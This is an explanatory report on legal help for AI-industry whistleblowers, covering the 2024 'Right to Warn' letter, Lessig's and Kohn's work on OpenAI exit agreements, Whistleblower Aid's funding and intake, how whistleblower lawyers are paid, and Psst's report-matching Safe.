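4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to raise concerns publicly.

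The fourth request drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that leaks of confidential information from leading developers could be "outright dangerous", and that the policy would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right. He preferred a right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the signatories, also thought the request was "asking a lot". Achiam's criticism was somewhat unfair, since the signatories proposed public disclosure only as a last resort. But they did not say who would decide that the other processes had failed, and in practice the employee would often make that decision.

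The signatories also complained that whistleblower law does not cover dangers that are not illegal. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, was more optimistic. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports his view that about 45 states, including California, have public-policy exceptions to at-will employment, and that these should protect a developer who has a valid concern about a catastrophe. These exceptions let employees sue over a dismissal that violates an important public policy. California's courts, however, look for that policy in a constitution, statute or regulation. An employee worried about a danger that none of these addresses would be relying on a judge to extend the exception, and would learn whether it applied only after losing the job.

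The letter contained very little about specific dangers inside OpenAI. Platformer's title *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was a fair question, and Kokotajlo partly answered it on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast. He said it was "tricky" to give details because he was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. OpenAI's reversal in May had freed him to give his opinion of the company, but not to reveal its secrets. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had nothing he wanted to warn about, but signed because he thought employees should have the right to give a warning if they ever wanted to.

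OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous staff hotline, open since April. A company hotline falls well short of the second request, for a process that would also reach regulators and an independent organization. There has been some movement on the first request. AIWI reports on a January 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. The index checked whether companies had stated that their confidentiality and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero.

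### What Lessig did

Lessig founded Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licenses, and had earlier represented Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. Kokotajlo said on *Hard Fork* that Lessig offered his services for free after the first Vox article. Other former employees were contacting Kokotajlo at the time, and he referred them to Lessig.

When Lessig described the work in an interview with Gazetteer SF about a week after the letter, he was representing 15 former employees, five more than when he had written about it for CNN the week before. Only 11 of the letter's signatories came from OpenAI, so at least four of his clients had not signed it, even anonymously.

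Lessig said he was considering "every legal option", including legislation and, if necessary, a lawsuit against OpenAI, so that his clients could talk about risks without fear of being sued. He said they still felt that speaking out might make them liable, despite Altman's promises.

Lessig also briefly argued that, in California, vested options count as wages and an employer cannot make a departing worker sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive wages already earned. The case law is mixed. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), California's highest court treated restricted shares as wages that an employee earns when they vest, which supports his argument. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), however, a federal appeals court held that stock options are not wages. OpenAI's profit participation units were neither restricted shares nor ordinary options, and no court seems to have ruled on them.

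| Date | Event | Lessig's involvement by then |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Kokotajlo resigns and refuses to sign | None |
| May 11 | Kokotajlo describes the equity he gave up | None |
| May 17 | Vox publishes the exit terms | None |
| May 18 | Altman says OpenAI will not take vested equity | At most an offer of help |
| May 23 | OpenAI releases most former staff from their promises | Possibly advising in private |
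| June 1 | Anthropic begins removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements | Possibly advising in private |
| June 4 | The "Right to Warn" letter appears | Representing the group |
| Mid-June | Lessig has 15 clients | Public |
| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes a policy that recognizes employees' right to report to government agencies | Public |
| April 2025 | Twelve former employees ask to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI | Files the request |

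One employee's refusal, a journalist's reporting and a great deal of public anger were enough to make OpenAI back down on vested equity within a day of the first Vox article. Lessig may have privately influenced the May 23 message, but nothing published suggests it. Anthropic's change also came before the letter, though it became widely known only in July, when an Anthropic cofounder described it on LessWrong.

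Lessig's legal help may have given some signatories the confidence to use their names, and others the confidence to sign at all. Lessig also argued publicly for a right to warn. *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024), a podcast published on June 25, covers how far such a right should reach and why it is needed. Lessig compared the right to having fire alarms in schools.

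No lawsuit against OpenAI on behalf of the 15 seems to have followed, and it is not clear that they needed one once the company backed down. A lawyer for clients in this position mostly reads contracts and tells them what they can safely say, and attorney-client privilege keeps that work private. Lessig told Gazetteer SF that he could not reveal his advice. His clients may have found it extremely valuable, but outsiders cannot measure its value, so a donor deciding whether to pay for more such work would have to rely largely on what clients choose to tell them.

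### Could the former employees have paid?

One commenter on the lawyer's Effective Altruism Forum post argued against giving former OpenAI staff free lawyers, writing, "They have the resources to coordinate and hire their own lawyers." The commenter added that firms that represent employees had probably already contacted them because the story was in the news. Another commenter guessed that an opinion from a California employment lawyer would cost in the low thousands of dollars, for a few hours at a few hundred dollars an hour.

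Paying $3,000 for advice about $1.7 million of equity is an easy decision for someone in Kokotajlo's position, and most people leaving OpenAI could afford it.

A commenter who favored free legal help replied that the point was to benefit people other than the client. The commenter said a strong public argument that the contracts were unenforceable would make every former employee more willing to speak or seek advice. The commenter also thought that many people would never question their agreements because they wanted a quiet life, and that the public was losing whatever they knew.

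This reply works because the person who pays for the advice is often not the one who benefits from it. An employee who has no plans to criticize OpenAI gains almost nothing from learning that they could. If 500 people had signed similar contracts and each bought a $3,000 opinion, they would have spent $1.5 million on roughly the same answer. A single published memo might cost $30,000 and still save them nearly all of that money. On LessWrong, one person suggested that donors repay part of Kokotajlo's loss. Another made a similar argument for funding a legal challenge instead, since a ruling would protect everyone with the same contract.

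The objection also depends on former employees being able to coordinate easily. OpenAI's agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed, so they could not safely look for others to share a lawyer with. The low estimate covered only a legal opinion, and the commenter who gave it acknowledged that someone about to risk massive liability might want a much deeper study. Defending a lawsuit would cost far more still, possibly more than someone who cannot yet sell their shares could afford.

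But the reply supports publishing a memo more than it supports giving free private advice, and most of what Lessig provided was private. His public explanation of the wage argument was only a few sentences long, too little for a cautious former employee to rely on. The representation does not seem to have produced a detailed public analysis of the contracts. A future funder of similar work could reasonably ask the lawyer to publish any general conclusions the clients are willing to share. The free private advice could then go to people who are short of money or whose contracts differ from the standard one.

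### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, separately represented one or more confidential clients, who may or may not overlap with Lessig's. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn says only that "one or more" current or former employees asked the firm whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were legal. The firm's work was not necessarily free in the same sense as Lessig's, because lawyers who bring cases to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, can take a share of any government award.

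The firm concluded that the agreements violated the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, and might also break federal laws against obstructing justice. It filed a complaint with the SEC, and on July 1, 2024, it wrote to the agency's chairman to urge a vigorous and immediate investigation of the agreements and any misconduct they had deterred employees from reporting.

The main theory rests on SEC Rule 21F-17, made under Dodd-Frank, which forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In its report on the July letter, *The Washington Post* said the whistleblowers objected that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them waive government whistleblower awards, and contained non-disparagement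 clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC.

This theory avoids the problem that troubled the letter's signatories. Kohn did not have to show that OpenAI's models were dangerous, or that the danger was illegal, because the alleged violation was in the contract itself. He also did not have to show that the contract had silenced anyone. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting. Kohn's firm had brought that complaint, which it describes as the first successful one of its kind. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 over its separation agreements.

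Going by those sums, an SEC fine might have been too small to matter to OpenAI. An order to rewrite the agreements and tell former employees about their rights would have been more useful. Even that would have protected only reports to the SEC about securities law, not a conversation with a journalist about an unsafe model.

No enforcement action against OpenAI over the complaint seems to have become public by December 2026. The SEC does not normally announce that it is investigating a company or has decided not to, so the lack of news could mean either.

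The complaint got the attention of Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024, citing the complaint and press reports, and asked him to confirm that OpenAI had removed provisions that could penalize employees for raising concerns. Senator Grassley followed in August with questions about possible SEC investigations, changes to the agreements, and how many employees had asked to give information to federal authorities. Nine months later he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Under the policy OpenAI published in October 2024, employees may report to government agencies, including the SEC. The company says the policy had long existed internally, so the complaint may have affected its publication more than its content.

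### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Lessig's clearest court work for former OpenAI employees was in the lawsuit brought by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. On April 11, 2025, Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a document from people who are not parties to a case but want to inform the judge, on behalf of 12 former employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them. Four had signed the 2024 letter: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that he was local counsel, the lawyer who works with an outside attorney in a particular court.

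The 12 opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure in a way that could end its nonprofit's control. According to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025), they argued that removing that control would contradict OpenAI's founding mission and betray the employees and donors who had relied on it. In a separate declaration, one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements.

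Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Under OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024, attacking the chief executive in a court filing could have put that equity at risk. No one has reported that OpenAI cancelled his shares or those of the other 11, which is some evidence that the company has kept its promise.

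On May 1, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the former employees permission to file their brief. She wrote in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues she had to decide. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so 12 people's recollections of what OpenAI had promised were of little use. The court had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an advocacy group, when it was deciding whether to block the restructuring, a question that included the public interest. The former employees might have done better by filing sooner, or by giving evidence as witnesses for one of the parties.

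Four days after the ruling, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. That was much of what the former employees had wanted, but OpenAI attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and on May 18 the jury found that he had sued too late.

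## Whistleblower Aid and the ways whistleblower lawyers are paid

Lessig could represent former OpenAI employees for free because he had a professor's salary. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law office in Washington, D.C., takes on clients every year and needs money to pay its staff. Its clients have included Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security.

### Who founded it and who funds it

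John Tye and Mark Zaid started Whistleblower Aid in 2017. Zaid is a national security lawyer, and Tye had worked on internet freedom at the State Department before publicly objecting to US government surveillance. At first they mainly served federal employees. In its 2020 tax filing, which Siviq reproduces, the group reported that Tye had deferred most of his salary until late 2019 because donations were too low. At the end of 2020 it still owed $915,605 on loans from its officers or other senior people.

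The later filings in ProPublica's *Values United* (the group's legal name) show how much it depends on donors.

| Year | Income | Share from donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.46 million | 99.9% | $2.02 million |
| 2021 | $2.19 million | 100% | $2.29 million |
| 2022 | $3.72 million | 90.5% | $2.05 million |
| 2023 | $1.26 million | 95.9% | $1.89 million |
| 2024 | $1.36 million | 97.9% | $2.14 million |

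Whistleblower Aid's income peaked the year after Haugen went public and fell by two-thirds the next year, while spending stayed near $2 million. By the end of 2024, the group owed $517,261 more than it owned. Its budget that year was only slightly more than what Kokotajlo had at stake at OpenAI, so single grants matter a good deal. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Whistleblower Aid* lists one of $200,000 from the Endeavor Foundation and one of $30,000 from the CS Fund. An AI insider whose case could last for years should ask who would take it over if the money ran out.

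Whistleblower Aid says its work is free "unless we recover a monetary award". AIWI's directory profile, *Whistleblower Aid*, describes the exception as a small share of SEC awards. The percentage does not seem to be public, so a client may want to ask for it before signing. From 2020 to 2024 the group reported $432,874 in income from its services, about 4% of its total income. That figure would probably include any share of an award, so these shares seem to have brought in little so far. An older version of the group's website also promised to spend any legal fees it won in court on helping other whistleblowers.

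Whistleblower Aid's chief legal counsel, Andrew Bakaj, is a former US intelligence officer, and its senior counsel, Kyle Gardiner, also runs its operations. According to AIWI, the group's lawyers are licensed in the District of Columbia, Maryland, New York and Connecticut. Most leading US AI developers are in California, so their employees would probably need a second lawyer for a dispute about their jobs. The group often works with outside firms anyway. In 2020 it gave three of them $500,117, a quarter of its spending, and paid another $176,007 to a company that provides personal protection.

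### From the first message to a filing

Whistleblower Aid asks people with sensitive information to write only through SecureDrop, a system for sending anonymous messages. According to its *SecureDrop* page, they need a personal laptop, a Wi-Fi network with no link to them, such as a café's in another neighborhood, and Tor, a browser that hides their location. Whistleblower Aid tells anyone who cannot follow the steps exactly not to make contact at all.

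Whistleblower Aid wants much more in a first message than LASST does. It asks for a dated account of the wrongdoing, the person's job, how they learned of it, who they have already told, and any retaliation or legal proceedings. People can leave out their name. The group says it treats every message as privileged, even from people it turns away. An AI insider who suspects no violation of law should still leave out technical details, as in a first message to any lawyer.

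Whistleblower Aid aims to tell people within about two weeks if it is turning them down, and deletes their messages 30 days later. If it wants the case, it represents the person only after they prove their identity and both sides sign a retainer, the contract that makes them lawyer and client.

Whistleblower Aid chooses which cases to take. It asks for a claim of "waste, fraud, abuse or illegality" and, according to AIWI, also looks for a strong public interest. It will consider a case where it is unclear whether the law was broken, but someone must at least suspect that it was. The misdescribed test results in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case would probably be enough. An employee worried about a reckless release that involved no deception might well have to seek help elsewhere.

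Once a client signs a retainer, the lawyers work out which agencies or committees could act, prepare the documents and file them. The group also has its own staff for security, press work and psychological support. According to AIWI, the group doesn't give clients money, so a client who loses their salary needs a grant from another organization.

### Haugen and Zatko

Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who had copied tens of thousands of internal pages, became a client of Whistleblower Aid in 2021. The Information reports that the organization helped redact the pages, managed their release to the press, helped organize a Senate hearing and flew her to Washington to testify. *The Wall Street Journal* published its stories about the pages in September. Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified in the Senate two days later.

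Her lawyers also filed at least eight complaints with the SEC. The agency does not regulate what social media does to teenagers, so they argued that Facebook had misled investors by making public statements that its own research contradicted. The SEC does not seem to have publicly acted against the company over those complaints.

Haugen had a large effect in other ways, though some accounts exaggerate it. In its collection of AI and technology cases, AIWI credits her with significantly influencing the introduction of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. But the European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government had published a draft in May 2021, before her disclosures became public. She may have influenced the final texts. AIWI also mentions a 5% fall in Facebook's share price. The shares fell by about that much on October 4, 2021,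 but Facebook's services were also down worldwide for hours that day. The clearest result is that Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first stories.

Twitter had already dismissed Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", in January 2022. The company said he had performed poorly, while he said its security was dangerously weak and that executives had hidden this from the board and regulators. That summer Whistleblower Aid and its co-counsel, now called Katz Banks Kumin, sent disclosures to the SEC, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and committees of Congress. Weak security is not always illegal, but Twitter had promised in a 2011 FTC settlement to protect users' data, so his lawyers could argue that it had broken that promise. Zatko testified in the Senate in September.

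The money Zatko received came from Twitter, before his disclosures. According to press reports, the company agreed in June 2022 to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. The settlement reportedly barred him from discussing Twitter in public but left him free to file government complaints and testify to Congress. The order of events may be useful to an AI insider with a large equity claim, since Zatko settled with the company first, kept his right to go to the authorities, and then used it.

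### Recent technology clients

On May 14, 2025, six current and former Meta researchers sent Congress a disclosure about child safety, mostly in virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified in September. The other four stayed anonymous, including Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge, who still worked at Meta. The company had dismissed both by the following summer.

Lawyers for DeFriez and Sevedge gave the two men's account in a letter of July 1, 2026, which Grassley (2026) attached to his questions to Meta. According to the letter, Meta told DeFriez in January that a reorganization had eliminated his job, though as far as he knew he was the only person on his team let go. It dismissed Sevedge in May, on the day he was due to travel for a research project. The lawyers call this retaliation and say that both men had excellent reviews, but no court has yet tested their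 account.

The letter is a useful guide to how anonymity fails, even if a court decides that the dismissals had another cause. The men had used pseudonyms, but their statements described their roles and the concerns they had raised internally. *The Washington Post* quoted word for word a message that DeFriez had personally received. Meta keeps records of who opens which file, and at least one document that went to Congress carried a code identifying the employee who had downloaded it. AI developers can presumably identify employees in the same ways. Before sending a document to anyone, an insider's lawyer should ask how many people saw it and consider describing it instead.

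The two organizations divided the work. Whistleblower Aid represents DeFriez and Sevedge on their disclosures, and Katz Banks Kumin on their dismissals.

Another 2025 client, government employee Daniel Berulis, alleged that the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had taken sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board.

Whistleblower Aid does not seem to have publicly acknowledged any client who worked on frontier AI models, though it may well have AI clients who want to remain anonymous. Meta trains such models, but Whistleblower Aid's known clients from Meta worked on other products. AIWI says that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases involve technology and that Whistleblower Aid is prepared to bring in AIWI's experts for AI cases. Still, an AI insider who approaches Whistleblower Aid would be relying on its experience with social media companies and government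 agencies.

### Donations, contingency fees, fee-shifting and awards

Donations pay a lawyer whether or not the case succeeds, and even if the client decides to do nothing. Grants to outside lawyers work the same way. But donors can lose interest, as Whistleblower Aid's income after 2022 suggests.

Under a contingency fee, the lawyer is paid only if the case brings in money, and takes a share of it, commonly 30 to 40%. Even if the case brings in nothing, the client may still owe expenses such as court costs, depending on the contract.

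Under fee-shifting, the losing employer pays the employee's lawyer. Courts usually multiply a reasonable number of hours by a reasonable hourly rate, so the fee can be larger than what the employee wins. Kohn, Kohn, and Colapinto's *Our Firm's Hourly Fee Rates* lists $902 an hour for a lawyer with eight to ten years' experience and $1,612 for one with 30 or more. If an employee had lost $100,000 in pay and the lawsuit took 400 hours, the fee at the lower rate would be $360,800, and few lawyers would take the case without fee-shifting.

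Under California's SB 53, if an employee sues an AI developer for violating the law's whistleblower protections and wins, the court may order the developer to pay the employee's reasonable attorney's fees. The law also makes winning easier, because once a dismissed employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

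But the judge may refuse to award fees, and the provision covers only successful lawsuits by the safety staff whom SB 53 protects. A lawyer who spends 40 hours helping an employee report a danger safely, so that the employer never retaliates, gets no fees under SB 53.

The fourth source of money is a government award. Some agencies pay people whose information leads to a successful case, and the lawyer takes an agreed share of the award as a contingency fee.

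| Source | Who bears the cost | What has to happen first | Where it leaves a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Donors | The organization accepts the case | Money may run out |
| Contingency fee | The client, from a settlement or judgment | The client wins or settles | No help if the client has lost nothing |
| Fee-shifting | The losing employer | The client wins in court | Advice before any retaliation |
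| Share of a government award | The client, from the award | The agency collects money | Dangers that break no law |

### How an SEC award works

The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The award is 10 to 30% of the money the agency collects. It comes from a fund financed by violators' payments, so it does not reduce what harmed investors get back. A person can report anonymously and still claim an award, but only through a lawyer.

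Suppose an AI developer falsely tells investors that an outside laboratory has tested its new model. An employee reports this through a lawyer, and the SEC collects $5 million from the company. If the SEC awards the employee 20% of that, the award is $1 million. With a 30% contingency fee, the lawyer receives $300,000 and the employee keeps $700,000 before tax.

In practice the award in such a case could be larger. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency starts from the full 30% if it expects the award to be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, such as delaying the report without good reason. That would make the award $1.5 million, with $450,000 for the lawyer and $1.05 million for the client. The SEC can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help.

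Suppose instead that the employee is concerned because the model can help people carry out cyberattacks. The company has said nothing false about the model, and no law forbids releasing it. The employee's lawyer takes the concern to a government agency, an official calls the company, and the company delays the release for two months to strengthen the safeguards. Nobody pays a sanction, so the lawyer and the client receive nothing. The public may have gained far more than it did from the $5 million fraud case.

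A lawyer working on contingency also has to consider the odds. If the fraud case takes 200 hours at $902 an hour, the lawyer puts in $180,400 of time for a possible $300,000 fee, and needs about a 60% chance of success to break even. The hourly rate includes profit, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. If the sanction were $50 million and the percentages and hours stayed the same, the fee would be $3 million and a 6% chance would be enough. Private lawyers therefore have good reason to prefer very large cases with strong documentary evidence.

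Few tips have close to a 60% chance of success. In fiscal year 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. Most of those awards would have come from tips in earlier years, so the figures don't give a success rate, but the rate is clearly low. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, calls the total awarded a steep decline from previous years. It also counts only one AI-related fraud case under the SEC's current leadership as of March 2026.

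Awards can still be very large. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes a single award in April that nearly matched the total for fiscal 2025. The company had misled investors about the success of one of its units.

### Which AI cases could pay a lawyer

Some AI safety cases may not need donated legal work, because some safety problems are also securities fraud. A developer that raises billions from investors makes many statements about its models, and securities fraud law covers private companies too. If one of those statements is false and important enough to affect an investment, an employee who can prove it may find a lawyer willing to work for a share of any award.

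*Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (The Washington Post, 2026) describes a former Google employee's complaint to the SEC. The former employee alleges that Google staff helped the contractor use the company's Gemini AI to identify objects, including soldiers, in drone footage. Google's published principles at the time ruled out using AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google had also included those principles in its federal filings, so the former employee accuses it of misleading investors. Google replied that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use.

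Google's answer may be a good one in a fraud case, where the false statement must matter to investors, but it is much less relevant to whether the company should have helped. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, so it would be harder to argue that giving the same help today misled investors, though the help would be no less dangerous. Paying lawyers through securities awards gives them a reason to look for broken promises, but little reason to pursue a company that promises nothing about safety. The complaint over OpenAI's exit agreements was similarly limited because it concerned the contracts and not the models.

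Government contracts are probably the more promising route. Under the False Claims Act, a company that cheats the government can owe three times the loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25% of the recovery if the government joins the lawsuit and 25 to 30% if it does not. If the case succeeds, the company also pays the whistleblower's legal fees. The lawyer takes part of the whistleblower's 15 to 30% share, which AIWI's guide mistakenly gives as the lawyer's fee.

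AI developers now sell to the government, including the Pentagon. If one charged an agency for a model after falsely certifying that it had passed required safety tests, and the government lost $10 million, the company could owe $30 million. A 20% share would give the employee $6 million, of which the lawyer would receive $2.4 million under a 40% contingency fee. A private firm would readily take a safety lawsuit like this. These private lawsuits also became a little more secure in September 2026, when a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to their constitutionality, according to Phillips & Cohen.

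Retaliation cases can also pay well, and AI salaries make them more attractive to lawyers than most. If the company illegally fired the researcher who would lose $4.5 million in unvested shares by leaving, and a court awarded the full amount, a 35% contingency fee would be about $1.6 million, five times the lawyer's fee in the SEC example. A private lawyer would at least want to hear about such a case, though a court might award much less because nobody can be sure the researcher would have stayed until the shares vested. An arbitration clause could also keep the case out of court.

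Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, is trying this route. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he sued in a California court in June, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly complained about the safety of its chatbot. The company fired him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so he will probably have to rely on older state law. California's general whistleblower statute also lets a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but the employee must have reasonably believed that the employer broke some law.

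All these cases require a false statement, a broken law or an illegal dismissal, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers involve none of these. Taking those dangers to Congress is also unpaid work, since Congress gives no awards. A whistleblower may also have no claim to money that a government wins in court. Sattizahn testified in New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta, in which a jury awarded the state $375 million in March 2026. A witness in such a case ordinarily gets no share, whereas an SEC sanction of that size could have brought an award of $37.5 million to $112.5 million.

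Donated legal work matters most before anyone has retaliated, when an employee wants to know whether a danger is illegal, whom they may tell, and how to report it without losing their job. At that point there is usually no payout from which a lawyer could take a share. Donors who want to help AI insiders should therefore fund early advice and legal help for those reporting dangers that aren't illegal, and leave strong fraud cases to firms that can earn a fee from them.

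## Psst and the pooling of concerns from several employees

Free legal advice helps only people who are willing to go to a lawyer alone. Ten employees of an AI developer might read the same alarming test results and each wait for another to speak. Jennifer Gibson, a whistleblower lawyer who co-founded Psst in September 2024, calls this the first-mover problem. She told TIME that "nobody wants to be first," so colleagues who share a concern may never find out about each other.

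Silence can be the sensible choice for each of ten employees who share a concern, even if all of them would gladly speak together. Meetings don't reliably bring the concern into the open. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. A worried employee in such a meeting sees nine colleagues who seem calm and may conclude that nobody else is worried.

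Sometimes employees do speak up, but separately. Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025) relays Gibson's account of three Meta insiders who knew how the company was moderating posts about the war in Gaza. Each had a piece of the story and took it to a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out.

Psst tries to solve both problems with the Safe, a website that opened in January 2025. Technology and government workers can leave an encrypted account of a concern there and ask Psst not to contact them unless someone else reports something similar.

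### From a deposit to a joint disclosure

The depositor describes the concern in writing and can tag it with the employer, the department and the type of concern. According to the Safe's instructions, as Psst gave them in August 2026, the depositor also chooses what happens next:

- **Advice now.** Psst's lawyers read the deposit and help the person understand their options. They aim to reply within three business days.
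- **Wait for a match.** The deposit stays encrypted until another one resembles it.
- **Save it privately.** Nobody reads the deposit, but its date stamp could later help to show what the employee knew and when.

For people who choose to wait, Psst's lawyers compare the tags. If two deposits seem to be about the same thing, a lawyer decrypts both, checks that they match, and contacts each depositor separately. Neither learns who the other is or what the other wrote unless that person agrees. If both consent, Psst introduces them, and they can plan a joint disclosure with its lawyers. Either can decline, and someone who joins can remain anonymous to the public.

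Psst then helps the group decide whether to approach a journalist, a regulator or a member of Congress. It picks reporters who specialize in the subject and prefers to give them a fairly complete story.

In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, an evaluator knows what the model did in testing but can't show that the company's false statement about the results was deliberate. Someone in communications may know how the company came to make that statement but may not understand the test. Their accounts together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

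Psst is not entirely consistent about when depositors consent to decryption. According to the Safe's instructions, a lawyer decrypts the deposits to confirm a match before contacting anyone, but Psst's home page suggests that matched depositors choose whether to have their information decrypted. For anyone who would mind a lawyer reading their account without asking again, it is safer to assume that the instructions are right.

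### Lawyers still do the matching by hand

Psst has planned automatic matching from the start. In an early appeal for donations, it said it would release a second version of the Safe in early 2025 that would use a large language model to find patterns across deposits. According to Psst's *About US*, it was still advertising in June 2026 for an engineer to build the next version on a contract of about three months. On December 4, 2026, Psst's *Safe* page still listed pattern recognition as a feature of "upcoming versions".

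Psst is small, which may explain much of the delay in automating its matching. It started with a $400,000 grant and $16,000 from individuals, and had five employees in August 2025. The delay has probably caused few missed matches, because a lawyer can compare the tags on a few dozen deposits in an afternoon. The main benefit of automation would be privacy. Gibson told TIME that she wants to remove herself from the process "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match."

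Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst in 2025 on a way to do this. Nora Trapp, a senior engineer there, describes a prototype called the Rendezvous Protocol. The depositor's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as Psst, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organizations.

If there are five servers and any three fragments are enough to rebuild the report, two dishonest servers cannot rebuild it by themselves, and the report can still be recovered if two servers fail or refuse to cooperate. When a second report arrives with the same tags, each server sends its fragments to Psst, which reassembles the two reports and decrypts them with its own key. The recipient can also require more than two matching reports.

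The tags are the protocol's weak point. The Applied Social Media Lab defines a match as two reports with the same company and the same issue type, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". In the hypothetical case, if the evaluator chose "AI safety" and the communications employee chose "fraud", the protocol would not match their reports. It would also match reports from two employees who both chose "AI safety", even if one was worried about cyberattacks and the other about teenagers using a chatbot.

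A lawyer or a language model could catch mistakes like these, but only by reading the text. The lab's other prototype could let a program read the text without exposing it to people. It would run the matching program in a sealed part of the processor that even the computer's owner cannot inspect. The depositor's device could check which program was running there before sending anything. Depositors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Trapp acknowledges that some of these chips have had security flaws.

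### Information escrows and Callisto

Psst describes the Safe as an information escrow, a system that holds a person's report and releases it only on agreed conditions, such as a second matching report. Ayres and Unkovic proposed such systems in *Information Escrows* (2012) to reduce the disadvantage of being the first to report. In one of their examples, a victim of sexual harassment files a private complaint that goes to the authorities only if someone else accuses the same person.

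The nonprofit Callisto built a very similar system for American colleges. Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* explains that students could write a report of what had happened and place it in escrow. If another student named the same perpetrator, the college received both reports. Callisto later planned a version that would connect matched survivors with a lawyer instead of their college, according to the New York Health Foundation. Gibson says the Safe is loosely modeled on Callisto, and it also sends matches to a lawyer.

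Most people who waited for a match on Callisto did not get one. In its report on the 2017–18 school year, Callisto said that 10% of the records in its escrow had matched since 2015, as had 15% of those entered during that school year. Dordulian Law Group's *Callisto*, a law firm's blog post, gives a more recent figure of about one survivor in 40.

Callisto also reported that students who visited its website were six times more likely to report an assault to their college or the police than survivors who did not. But people who look up a reporting website are probably already more inclined to report, so much of that difference may not be due to the site.

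Matching reports was easier for Callisto than it is for Psst, because a perpetrator's name or phone number either matches or doesn't, while two engineers may describe the same danger in quite different words. But a survivor may wait years for a second victim to come forward, whereas an AI employee's fellow witnesses often already work in the same office.

According to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in the Safe. The matching system had found at least one pair of colleagues with similar concerns. Gibson could not give details, so outsiders don't know whether the two colleagues disclosed anything.

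Most people had asked to speak to a lawyer right away. If that was also true of the 55 depositors, at most 27 were waiting for a match, spread across the technology industry and the government. One matched pair among 27 people would be a match rate of about 7%, close to Callisto's early rate, but one match is too few to estimate a rate from. Gibson hoped for a couple of hundred requests by the end of the second year. Psst does not seem to have published a figure since.

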